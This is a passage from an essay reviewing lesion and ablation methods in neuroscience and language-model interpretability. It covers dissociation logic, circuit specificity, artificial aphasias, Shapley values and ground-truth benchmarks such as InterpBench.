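A researcher who wants to remove F and leave G alone should end up with (2, 0).

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Zero the first neuron | (0, 4) |
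| Zero the second neuron | (5, 0) |
| Remove everything along F's direction | (1.28, −0.96) |
| Subtract F's own contribution | (2, 0) |

Zeroing the first neuron removes all of G and part of F. Zeroing the second removes only part of F, and the rest looks like a much stronger G. Removing everything along F's direction targets a feature, but it also removes part of G because the two directions overlap. Only subtracting F's own contribution leaves G intact, which requires knowing both F's direction and its strength on this input.

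Sparse autoencoders are meant to estimate both. If the estimates are good, a researcher can remove one feature from a component and keep the others. Patching a single direction can also have a clearer effect than patching everything at once, as Makelov and colleagues found in the residual stream.

The drawback is that the target becomes an estimate. The architecture defines which numbers belong to a head, but a feature depends on the method that found it. If two autoencoders are trained with different settings, one may have a single feature for French where the other has separate features for French verbs and French names. An autoencoder's reconstruction is also only approximate, so using it in place of the activation changes more than the chosen feature. A direction that a researcher has found by searching for a large effect may work through a dormant pathway, as the direction in GPT-2 small's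 MLP layer did.

Neuroscientists face a similar choice when they silence an area that contains several kinds of cell. If they use light to suppress all the excitatory neurons in the area, they stop everything those neurons do, whether or not it matters for the task. They can target a narrower group with a genetic marker, but a marker identifies a cell's type, not its function. Slonina and colleagues caution that the behavioural effects of silencing one type may not hold for another.

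Narrower targeting can also have the opposite of the intended effect. When Li and colleagues used weak light to excite only the inhibitory neurons that produce somatostatin, excitatory neurons in the middle of the cortex became more active, probably because somatostatin neurons also inhibit other inhibitory neurons.

Jou and colleagues tagged cells in the mouse hippocampus that were active during an experience. This comes closer to choosing a target by function, but it still selects whole cells. If a tagged cell also takes part in another memory, light will affect its role in both, just as zeroing a polysemantic neuron removes both of its signals. A researcher working on a network can try to subtract one signal from a neuron and leave the other, which no current method of silencing can do in a living cell.

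## If damage harms one task and spares another, is the part specialised?

Even a perfectly targeted lesion can mislead a researcher who tests only one task. Cutting a radio's power, for example, stops both the music and the news. Researchers therefore often test a second task. If damage to a part impairs task A and spares task B, the result is called a single dissociation. It suggests that the part is specialised for A, but doesn't establish it.

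### Why one patient is not enough

Suppose that tasks A and B draw on one shared resource, and that A needs more of it. A fails when less than 70% of the resource is left, and B fails when less than 40% is left. Damage that leaves 55% then impairs only A, although nothing in the system is specialised for A.

Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), cites a case from Karl Lashley's work on rats. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex, in any location, seriously disrupted a rat's habit of running a complex maze, but lesions of up to 50% had no effect on its habit of running a simpler maze. A 30% lesion anywhere in the cortex would therefore impair the complex-maze habit and spare the simpler one.

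In 1955 the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed looking for a second patient who has damage somewhere else and is impaired on B but not on A. The two patients form a double dissociation. The shared resource can't explain both results, because the second patient would need at least 70% of it to pass A and less than 40% to fail B.

The same argument works for any single resource, provided that having more of it never lowers a score. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the amounts left in two patients, and let $g_A(r)$ and $g_B(r)$ be the scores on the two tasks. If $r_1 \ge r_2$, then

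$$g_A(r_1) \ge g_A(r_2) \quad \text{and} \quad g_B(r_1) \ge g_B(r_2).$$

If two tasks depend on a single resource, the patient with more of it does at least as well on both, so two patients can't each outperform the other on a different task.

It is easy to compare the wrong scores here, as the psychologist Tim Shallice showed. Suppose that task A withstands mild damage and then collapses, while task B declines steadily:

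| Patient | Resource left | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95 | 80 |
| 2 | 20% | 5 | 20 |

Two patients who differ only in how much of a resource they have left can produce what looks like a double dissociation. Patient 1 does better on task A than on task B, and patient 2 shows the reverse, but patient 1 outperforms patient 2 on both tasks.

H.M. and another patient, K.F., form a famous double dissociation. H.M. could repeat six digits in order but could not form lasting memories of events. K.F. could repeat only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. The leading theory at the time was that memories enter long-term storage by way of short-term memory, so when Shallice first heard about K.F., he replied that such a case was theoretically impossible. The theory can explain H.M., who might have lost only the later stage, but it cannot explain K.F.

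### Double dissociation without modules

Neuropsychologists have often taken a double dissociation as evidence for modules, separate parts each with its own function. But a system can be more complicated than one shared resource and still have no module for either task.

A single process can produce a double dissociation if it helps one task and harms the other, a case the argument above excluded by assumption. For example, greater caution might make people more accurate but slower. Damage that increases caution would then improve accuracy and reduce speed, while damage that reduces caution would do the opposite. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, pointed out that single processes can mimic double dissociations and proposed a stricter test, the reversed association, in which two scores move together in one comparison and in opposite directions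 in another. A single process can't produce this pattern if each score either always rises or always falls as the process gets stronger.

Dunn and Kirsner returned to the question in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (*Cortex*, 2003). In the same issue, Kadlec and van Rooij's *Beyond Existence* showed that a reversed association doesn't prove that two processes are independent, either. Suppose that the first process has strength $p_1$ and determines the strength of the second, $p_2 = 1 - p_1^2$, and that the scores are $t_1 = p_1 + p_2$ and $t_2 = p_1$. As $p_1$ grows from 0 to 1, $t_2$ rises throughout, but $t_1$ rises only until $p_1$ reaches 0.5 and then falls.

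Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, offers everyday counterexamples. One person can be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another the reverse, but people don't have separate digestive systems for the two foods. He also compares writing on a blackboard with picking fruit. People normally do both standing up and with their dominant hand. Someone who injures that hand can pick fruit with the other but can't write, while someone with injured legs can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. The double dissociation arises because the tasks have different backup strategies, even though both normally use the same parts of the body.

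The best-known demonstration in a neural network is Plaut's (1995) *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*. As *Commentary on Thomas* recounts, Plaut trained a network to turn a word's spelling into its meaning, represented as a set of semantic features. Feed-forward connections carried signals from spelling towards meaning, and recurrent connections fed activity back. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract ones, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Although the network had no module for either kind of word, damage to the feed-forward connections mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections mainly impaired concrete words.

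In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria thinks he and Plaut disagree more about terminology than about results. If the two sets of connections count as modules, the double dissociation has correctly revealed them. In Bullinaria's own networks, which have a single route from input to output, damage usually impairs irregular items before regular ones and not the reverse. Apparent exceptions often come from networks so small that one neuron acts as a module. But he also found a real exception, in which general damage can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones.

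Even if Plaut's two sets of connections are modules, they are not modules for concrete and abstract words. Random damage within a single set could also produce either deficit, depending on which connections it removed. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports a similar result in another single-route network, and attributes the apparent double dissociations to the two tails of a bell curve. A researcher who damages a network hundreds of times and reports the two most extreme cases could find a double dissociation by chance.

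Davies replies that neuropsychologists only need a double dissociation to make one theory more plausible than its rivals, not to prove it. He argues that no scientific evidence guarantees the theory that explains it, and that researchers don't criticise reaction-time data on those grounds. The inference from a double dissociation relies on three assumptions: the mind has partly independent components, damage can remove components but not add new ones, and all healthy people have the same components.

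This is convincing for K.F., whose memory contradicted a specific theory. The last two assumptions are also much safer in an artificial network, because researchers can damage identical copies of it and the frozen weights can't reorganise. But researchers are usually trying to find out whether the network has partly independent components.

### Does a circuit belong to its task?

Circuit researchers usually test whether a circuit is necessary for its task, but the same components might be necessary for every task. Li and Subramani also checked for this possibility in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks were IOI, addition, Boolean logic, copying a colour from the prompt and two sets of science questions.

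They used EAP-IG and RelP, two automatic methods that estimate the effect of patching each component without running a separate experiment for it. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they kept the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept in at least half of the examples. To measure necessity, they ablated this circuit and, for comparison, a random set of components of the same size and type.

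Their measure of specificity, the specificity gap, is the number of accuracy points a task lost without its own circuit minus the average number it lost without one of the other five tasks' circuits. The table's last column gives the median share of a single example's circuit that also belonged to the task's circuit.

| Circuits made of | Method | Specificity gap (points) | Shared with task's circuit |
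|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 5.4 | 78.4% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 3.9% |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 4.5% |

Removing another task's heads and MLP layers was thus about as harmful as removing the task's own. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.23 for the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. Other researchers have taken shared components as a sign that two tasks use the same algorithm, but the model may simply need these components for everything.

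Some of the overlap is hard to avoid with such large units. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP layers, so the top 10% is 23 components. In the two Gemma models, 93.5% and 98.5% of the components in EAP-IG's circuits were MLP layers, and Gemma 2 2B has only 26 of those. Any two such circuits must share many layers, and each leaves few MLP layers for a matched random set. Removing most of a model's MLP layers would probably ruin its performance on any task, whichever task the researcher used to choose them.

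Li and Subramani also ablated only the components in one task's circuit that were not in another's. For most tasks, ablating these components harmed other tasks about as much as their own. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25% on average. But this is a single dissociation, and addition may just be easier to disrupt, as running Lashley's complex maze was.

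The neuron circuits come much closer to double dissociations, because for most tasks, removing the task's own neurons did far more harm than removing another task's. But the important neurons varied so much between examples that a task's circuit included only about 4% of those that mattered for a typical example. Removing IOI's neuron circuit had no effect on IOI, which is unsurprising because these circuits contained only MLP neurons and the known IOI circuit consists of attention heads.

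### Giving language models an aphasia test

Most tests of specificity count right and wrong answers. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, instead recorded the kinds of mistakes damaged models made, using a test based on the diagnosis of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. They took five models of about a billion parameters each and damaged one matrix in one layer at a time, setting a random 25, 50, 75 or 100% of its weights to zero. Each layer has seven such matrices, four in the attention part and three in the MLP.

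The damaged models described scenes, repeated phrases and answered questions about words and sentences. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each response for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning or halting speech. The full study covers 112,426 responses from 2,528 lesions. The researchers scored 6,000 texts from people with and without aphasia in the same way.

Damaging a layer's MLP caused symptoms about as often as damaging its attention (in 59.4% and 56.8% of responses, respectively), but the mix of symptoms differed. MLP lesions led to more vague, formulaic or off-topic responses, while attention lesions did relatively more harm to fluency and to the form of words. The distance between the two sets of symptom rates was 3.7 percentage points, or 8.1 points when the whole matrix was set to zero.

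Roll and colleagues found a difference even after matching the lesions for total symptoms or response length, so MLP lesions weren't simply larger. But the evidence for a double dissociation is lopsided. The six symptoms that MLP lesions increased most account for nearly all of the 3.7 points, so the symptoms that attention lesions increased more must differ by less than one point.

Symptom rates are also riskier evidence than accuracy because they can fall as damage gets worse. Some lesions made models print little but punctuation, which leaves few words to mispronounce or misuse. A moderate lesion could therefore cause many wrong words and few empty answers, while a severe lesion of the same part could cause few wrong words and many empty answers. This would look like a double dissociation even though the lesions differed only in severity.

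The symptoms also depended on the lesion's depth. Problems with grammar and meaning were most common after damage to early layers, while problems with fluency and word form peaked after damage about 60% of the way through the network. Lesions beyond about 70% had almost no effect. In a model with 7 billion parameters, ablating a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, so the pattern may not hold for larger models.

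Roll and colleagues warn that their lesions can put a model in states it never encountered in training, so they call the results a "controlled stress test" rather than a measure of what each part normally does. Replacing weights with their average instead of zero gave similar results, which is reassuring, although average weights can also produce such states.

### Lesions that ruin the whole model

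In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) used lesions to look for a part of a model that serves all languages. They trained each of six models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, further in English, Chinese and French to estimate which weights mattered for each language. They then set 1% of the weights to zero, either a "core" that mattered for all three languages or weights that mattered mainly for one.

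They measured the damage by how well the model's activations could predict brain activity. The brain data came from 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language during a scan. Removing the core reduced the correlation between predicted and actual activity by 60%. Removing one language's weights had a smaller effect, which was largest for speakers of that language.

The core lesion also destroyed Qwen2.5-7B's ability to predict text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 150,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 150,000, so the damaged model did far worse than guessing.

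Cui and colleagues accept that general degradation may explain part of the lost brain prediction. They give two reasons, neither of them strong, to doubt that it explains everything: removing random weights did less harm, and the losses were concentrated in the brain's language areas. Most randomly chosen weights matter little, so the random lesion probably damaged the model less than the core lesion did, even though the two were the same size. The intact models also predicted the language areas best, so prediction there could drop the most. The language-specific lesions are better evidence of specialisation, because their effects depended on which language the listener spoke.

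### Controls for general degradation

Random lesions are more informative if they match the target in type, size and layer. Li and Subramani matched type and size but not layer. Roll and colleagues' results show why layer matters. Lesioning a random set drawn mostly from late layers might do almost no harm, which would make any set of early components look special. Huang's comparison with other heads in the same layers avoids this problem.

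Graded damage can test the shared-resource explanation. A researcher ablates increasing amounts of part P, measures tasks A and B each time, then does the same for part Q. In the example with thresholds of 70% and 40%, A always fails before B, whichever part the researcher damages. If B fails first when Q is damaged, a single shared resource can't explain the result. With continuous scores, the researcher can plot the score on A against the score on B for every lesion. If both parts supply the same resource, all the points fall on one curve that never slopes downwards.

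Researchers can also compare lesions that do equal damage overall. Cui and colleagues suggest this for their own experiment. They could remove fewer core weights and more random weights until the two lesioned models had the same perplexity, then compare how well the models predict brain activity. If the core lesion still did more harm, general degradation would poorly explain the difference. But the result would depend on the measure used for matching, because two models can have the same perplexity on a mixed set of texts when one has lost French and the other English. Roll and colleagues concede that they did not perfectly match attention and MLP lesions by their effect on the model.

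### Can stroke patients provide a standard?

All these comparisons take place inside the model. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability needs an external standard. It proposes stroke patients as that standard, because a century of research has linked patients' language problems to damage in particular brain areas.

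Their method has three steps:

1. Using about 200 patients per test, fit a formula that predicts damage in 24 brain areas from the proportions of different errors, such as saying "goat" for "sheep".
2. Add random noise to the weights in one layer of a 13-billion-parameter model, give it the same test as the patients, and use the formula to turn its errors into a predicted brain lesion.
3. Find the five patients whose errors were most like the model's, and check whether their actual lesions resemble the predicted one more than those of five random patients do.

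They did, for 67% of the damaged models in picture naming and 68% in sentence completion. The average gains in correlation over random patients were small, at 0.013 and 0.071. Fridriksson and a co-author own stakes in companies that hold patents on the method.

The method makes this agreement likely for almost any set of errors, although Fridriksson and colleagues say it did not guarantee it. The formula predicts the lesion that patients with given errors tend to have. The comparison then uses patients with nearly the same errors, and the formula was fitted to those same patients. A program that produced errors at random could also pass. The 67% and 68% therefore mostly measure how well patients' errors predict their lesions, and provide little evidence about how the model works. Running the test on invented error profiles would show how much the model's own errors add.

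Models that made many errors of meaning matched damage to the brain's ventral language pathway, and models that made many errors of sound matched damage to the dorsal one. This finding has a similar problem, since Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may come from the patients used to fit the formula.

The stroke data are also a weak standard. Errors explained at most 26% of the variation in damage to any brain area. Strokes follow blood vessels and so damage neighbouring areas together, which shifted the inferred locations of functions by more than a centimetre in Mah and colleagues' simulations. The patients had chronic aphasia, so their brains, unlike the damaged models, had had time to reorganise. The links between brain areas and language problems were themselves inferred from lesion studies, so they can't independently show that reasoning from lesions works.

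The resemblance looks weaker still in Roll and colleagues' direct comparison. Trouble finding words appeared in 22.2% of the human texts but 0.3% of the models' responses, while repetitive loops appeared in 10.9% of the human texts and 43.4% of the models' responses. In a smaller set labelled by human experts, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did.

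Even a good match in symptoms might depend on the kind of damage. Delahunt, Maia and Kutz (2018), in *Built to Last*, simulated a moth's sense of smell and compared deleting neurons with a more realistic injury, swellings that weaken or block a neuron's signals. They calculated that deleting a given share of neurons should do as much harm as injuring 1.75 times that share. This was roughly true for the 30,000 receptor neurons in the antennae, whose signals the next stage pools. But for the far fewer specialised neurons deeper in the brain, deletion did about 50% less harm than predicted.

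A likely reason is that later neurons respond only above a threshold. Suppose that two neurons each send a signal of 10 to a third:

| Injury | Signals that arrive | Third neuron needs either signal to reach 6 | Third neuron needs both signals to reach 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and 10 | Fires | Fires |
| Delete one neuron | 0 and 10 | Fires | Silent |
| Halve both signals | 5 and 5 | Silent | Fires |

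Both injuries remove half of the total signal but have opposite effects.

Delahunt and colleagues were modelling head injuries, not strokes. A stroke kills cells, so deleting parts of a network models it better than weakening their signals does. But Fridriksson and colleagues changed random weights across a whole layer by random amounts, which resembles a stroke less than deletion does. Their models might make quite different errors if the same layers lost whole heads or neurons instead.

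## What do lesion methods find in systems whose workings are known?

Researchers have no independent way to check what a lesion method finds in stroke patients. Some have therefore tried lesion methods on systems that people designed, or on functions the researchers invented, so that they can compare the results with the right answers.

### Disabling transistors one at a time

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording examined the MOS 6502, the chip that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's video game console. Engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its parts connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 of the transistors they studied.

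"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. It disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Disabling any one of another 200 stopped two games, and any one of a further 186 stopped only one. Disabling any one of the remaining 45% had no effect.

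If disabling a transistor stops only Donkey Kong, the usual lesion inference is that the transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use. Suppose one transistor helps to carry a 1 from one digit to the next, and only Donkey Kong needs this carry before its first frame. Disabling the transistor stops only Donkey Kong of the games tested, but it would also stop any other game that needed the same carry. If disabling a second transistor stops only Space Invaders, the two results form a double dissociation, although neither game has its own hardware.

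The results also depend on how Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors. They forced each one to stay on rather than removing it, which amounts to choosing a replacement value. If a game needs a transistor only in its "on" state, the lesion changes nothing and the transistor looks irrelevant to that game.

Jonas and Kording think that lesions would be more informative if the processor repeated a single operation, such as addition, instead of running a whole game. The transistors whose loss stopped the processor would then at least all be related to addition. They doubt that even this would amount to understanding, because knowing where an operation happens is only a first step towards knowing how it works.

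A processor may be a poor stand-in for a brain, as they acknowledge. Neurons are analogue, each has far more inputs than a transistor, and brains evolved rather than being designed by a small team in a few years. But the chip should be easier to study in several ways, because it has only one type of transistor, it behaves the same way every time, and the experimenter can reach every part of it.

A difference between processors and trained networks weakens the Donkey Kong example. Engineers build a processor to run any program, and the instructions for Donkey Kong are in the game's memory, so no transistor could have been specialised for it. A trained network stores what it has learned in its weights, so one of its heads might be specialised for a task. But a language model takes part of its instructions from the prompt, and Li and Subramani found that very different tasks depended on many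 of the same heads and MLP layers. Researchers who test too few tasks could easily mistake a shared head for one specialised for a single task.

### Parts that matter in combination

Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time, so they could not detect parts that matter only in combination. The simplest cases are the AND and OR arrangements in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits. Suppose the behaviour scores 1 when it works and 0 when it fails.

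| Parts left | A OR B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Removing A or B alone has no effect in the OR arrangement but destroys the behaviour in the AND arrangement. The two losses add up to 0 for OR and 2 for AND, although A and B together account for a score of 1 in both cases.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this miscounting. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group earns among its members. To calculate it for a network, a researcher imagines starting with every part removed and restoring the parts one at a time in a random order. A part's Shapley value is the average amount by which the score rises when that part returns:

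$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of parts, $R$ runs over all $n!$ possible orders, $S_i(R)$ is the set of parts that return before part $i$, and $v$ is the score with only the listed parts present.

With two parts there are two orders. In the OR arrangement, whichever part returns first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. In the AND arrangement, the first part adds nothing and the second raises the score to 1. Each part comes first in one order and second in the other, so

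$$\gamma_A = \gamma_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

in both arrangements. The values now add up to 1, as they should, but they are the same for OR and AND.

An interaction term can tell the two apart. It compares what the parts contribute together with what each contributes alone:

$$I_{AB} = v(A,B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing),$$

where $\varnothing$ means that neither part is present. For OR this is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, and for AND it is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = +1$. A negative term means that the parts overlap, and a positive one that they achieve more together than separately.

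### Damaging a network with 19 neurons

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) looked for such interactions in a network with 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays Space Invaders. They used simulated evolution to shape both its wiring and its weights. Twelve input neurons (with negative labels) receive a summary of two frames of the game, and six output neurons represent the possible actions. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human player.

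The researchers first silenced every neuron and cut every connection, one at a time. Silencing input neuron −1 or −9 did the most harm, while silencing most of the others made little difference. Cutting the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more harm than cutting any other connection. But silencing neuron 0, which removes that connection and ten others, did no harm.

Fakhar and Hilgetag found the reason by looking at the neurons' activity. Neuron 0 stands for taking no action. Input neuron −4 excites it, and a connection from neuron 0 to itself inhibits it. Without that self-connection, neuron 0 overpowers the neurons for the other actions and the player stops moving. If the network also loses the input from neuron −4, nothing excites neuron 0 and the player moves again. This resembles the Sprague effect in neurology, in which a second brain lesion partly or completely reverses the deficit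 caused by the first.

A simplified version, in which the network either plays or freezes, fits in the same kind of table:

| Connections left | Score |
|---|---|
| Self-connection and input from −4 | 1 |
| Self-connection only | 1 |
| Input from −4 only | 0 |
| Neither | 1 |

Cutting only the input from −4 changes nothing, so a researcher who cuts one connection at a time would consider it irrelevant. But restoring the input before the self-connection lowers the score from 1 to 0, and restoring it afterward leaves the score at 1, so its Shapley value is the average of −1 and 0, or −½. The self-connection has a value of +½ by the same reasoning. The interaction term is $1 - 1 - 0 + 1 = +1$, the same as for AND, so it could not identify this arrangement either without the negative Shapley value.

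The estimates for the real network had the same signs. Across many combinations of damage, the self-connection had a large positive value and the input from −4 had a large negative one. These two connections interacted more strongly than any other pair.

Fakhar and Hilgetag could not test every combination, because 51 connections allow more than 2 quadrillion of them. They sampled 1,000 random orders of the neurons and another 1,000 of the connections, which gave about 70,000 different combinations of damage. The network played 16 games with each, or roughly 1.1 million games in total. The single removals took about 570,000 games, because each was repeated many more times. Estimating the interactions between all 1,275 pairs of connections required even more computation, so they used only 100 orders, which made those results less certain.

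They also measured how much each single removal changed the correlations between neurons' activities. Removals that changed these correlations more tended to lower the score more, but the changes were unrelated to the Shapley values. The link with the score made the ranking from single removals look better supported, but two measures can agree simply because both come from removing one part at a time.

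The Shapley values are also an imperfect standard. They ranked neuron 0 as the most important neuron, although the network plays just as well when only that neuron is removed. The calculation restores parts in random order, so on average half of the other parts are still missing when a given part returns. Its Shapley value therefore depends heavily on how it behaves in badly damaged networks, whose internal states the intact network may never reach. The study's best evidence is the mechanism itself. The Shapley values helped Fakhar and Hilgetag choose which connections to examine, but they note that such values measure how much a part contributes, not what it computes.

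### Invented functions in real stroke patients

Mah and colleagues tested lesion methods by inventing symptoms for 581 real stroke patients. In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) used the same scans to compare more methods, including one based on Shapley values.

They divided the brain into 41 areas and made one or two of them responsible for an imaginary ability. In the all-or-nothing versions, an area counted as either intact or destroyed. In the graded versions, the patient's score depended on how much of the area survived. The table gives each method's accuracy, the share of areas it correctly classified as responsible or not. The column for separate tests shows the accuracy of the better of two methods that consider one area at a time.

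| Invented ability | Separate tests | Machine learning | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One area, all-or-nothing | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| One area, graded | 46% | 96% | 95% |
| Two areas, both needed | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| Two areas, either enough | 47% | 98% | 93% |
| Two areas, product of what survives | 33% | 53% | 59% |
| Two areas, average of what survives | 33% | 52% | 64% |

The separate tests always found the responsible areas but also implicated many others, mostly ones that the same strokes tend to damage. Correcting for lesion size raised the tests' accuracy from 48% to 71% in the simplest case, still well below that of the methods that consider all areas together. For graded abilities that depend on two areas, those methods also implicated about half of the unrelated areas, but gave them only 8% to 19% of the total weight, compared with 87% for the separate tests.

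Zavaglia and colleagues call the last arrangement in the table redundant, but its two areas contribute additively, not as an OR. Losing either area subtracts half of the full score whether or not the other survives, so the interaction term is $1 - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2} + 0 = 0$.

The comparison also somewhat favors the machine-learning and Shapley methods. Zavaglia and colleagues trained each in two or three ways and kept the most accurate version. Nobody could do this for a real ability, because measuring accuracy requires knowing the answer. Some of the results with added noise are also hard to reconcile. For one noisy version of the "either enough" arrangement, Zavaglia and colleagues report that the machine-learning method was 100% accurate but placed 96% of its total weight on the wrong areas.

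In *Multivariate mapping of brain pathology*, Sperber and Umarova (2024) agreed that testing areas separately works badly but doubted that success with invented abilities would carry over to real ones. They ran the Lasso, a form of regression designed to explain a result with as few variables as possible, on 100 random groups of 120 patients drawn from 180 stroke patients. When they invented a deficit that came from a single region, the Lasso identified that region almost perfectly. When they used the patients' real scores for attention and for visuoconstructive ability (such as copying a drawing), the selected regions varied drastically from group to group.

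Their explanation is that a real ability may depend on many regions, and that strokes damage regions together. If ten regions are usually lost together and only one matters, any of the ten can predict the deficit, so small changes in the sample can change which one the method selects. Sperber and Umarova did not run Zavaglia and colleagues' methods on the real scores, so those methods may be more stable than the Lasso. Even so, the difference between the results for invented and real deficits is a good reason not to treat 100% accuracy in a simulation as an estimate of accuracy in patients.

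### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can also test a method on a system where there should be nothing to find. In 2009, a team put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose signal seemed to depend on the photographs, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability needs a similar check, using randomly initialised networks instead of a salmon.

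For their own example, they gave BERT, an older language model, random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions in which its activations varied were significantly correlated with whether a review was positive or negative. A simple classifier could also predict this from the activations better than chance.

Some of this may be real information. A network with random weights scrambles its input, but it still responds differently to "wonderful" and "awful", so a classifier can use the difference. This doesn't show that the network has learned to represent sentiment.

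This experiment involved no ablation or patching. Méloux and colleagues rely on earlier work for evidence about methods that intervene. Exhaustive searches of toy networks found several incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even when the weights were random. Sutter and colleagues proved that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, produce explanations for random networks. Makelov and colleagues also found a misleading direction in an MLP with randomized weights.

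Méloux and colleagues propose running the same method on networks that have the same architecture but random weights, and accepting a finding only if it is stronger than these networks would lead one to expect. In a simple version of such a test, a researcher analyses $K$ random networks and counts the number $k$ that score at least as high as the trained one. Then

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{K + 1}.$$

If none of 99 random networks matches the trained one, $p$ is 0.01. Méloux and colleagues applied a test of this kind to classifiers like the one above. It eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

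They call this a very low bar, and it is even lower for ablation. A random network cannot do the task, so ablating its heads cannot make it much worse, and almost any harmful ablation of the trained network would pass. Comparing the ablated components with random sets from the same trained network, as Li and Subramani did, is a harder test.

The deeper problem, in their view, is that several explanations often fit the same experiments equally well, and more data of the same kind cannot decide between them. In the OR arrangement, for example, if a researcher ablates everything outside the proposed circuit, "A alone" and "B alone" both pass the test, however many inputs the researcher tries. Ablating A and B separately and then together can settle the matter. If the behaviour survives the loss of either one but not of both, neither of the smaller circuits was a complete explanation.

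Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify in advance which interventions an explanation should predict and how to measure its errors. They also want researchers to report the whole range of explanations that fit, much as a clinical trial reports a confidence interval.

### Transformers with built-in circuits

A random network can reveal false discoveries but not missed ones, since it has no learned circuit to miss. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built 86 small transformers with known circuits. For 85 of them they started from short programs that Tracr can compile. But a compiled transformer is unrealistic, because most of its weights and activations are zero. They therefore trained new transformers to follow the programs, using three requirements:

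- The transformer must give the right answer when nobody intervenes.
- Each step of the program belongs to a chosen head or MLP layer. If the researchers replace that component's activation with its value on another input, the output must change exactly as the program's would after the matching change.
- If they do the same to a component outside the circuit, the answer must stay the same.

The researchers trained the 16 main models until the models met both intervention requirements on every held-out example. The third requirement is new, and in models trained without it, components outside the intended circuit often affected the answer.

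Even in the stricter models, some components outside the circuit mattered under zero ablation, although only those in the circuit mattered under mean ablation. Gupta and colleagues suggest that either the built-in circuits may not be entirely accurate or zero ablation may be unreliable. The training method makes the second explanation plausible, because a component outside the circuit can still supply a constant that later layers need.

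Gupta and colleagues then compared five automatic methods for finding circuits. They scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random connection inside the true circuit above a random one outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5 on average. ACDC, which ablates connections one at a time and drops those that make little difference, did significantly better than three of the other methods. Its scores were not significantly different from those of a version of attribution patching, which uses gradients (the output's sensitivity to small changes) to estimate the effect of every patch at once.

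This ranking may partly reflect how the models were made. Their gradients were unusually small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained them to meet the requirements perfectly, and small gradients put some of the lower-ranked methods at a disadvantage.

*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes a similar transformer with a built-in circuit for IOI. It also tests the methods on ordinary models, whose true circuits nobody knows. For these models, the score measures how closely circuits of many sizes reproduce the full model's logit difference, and 0 is a perfect match. The table compares the known circuit with GPT-2 small on the same task.

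| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: distance from full model (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, mean values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, optimal constants | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Attribution patching, averaged over several steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
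| Information flow, no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.74 | 0.03 |

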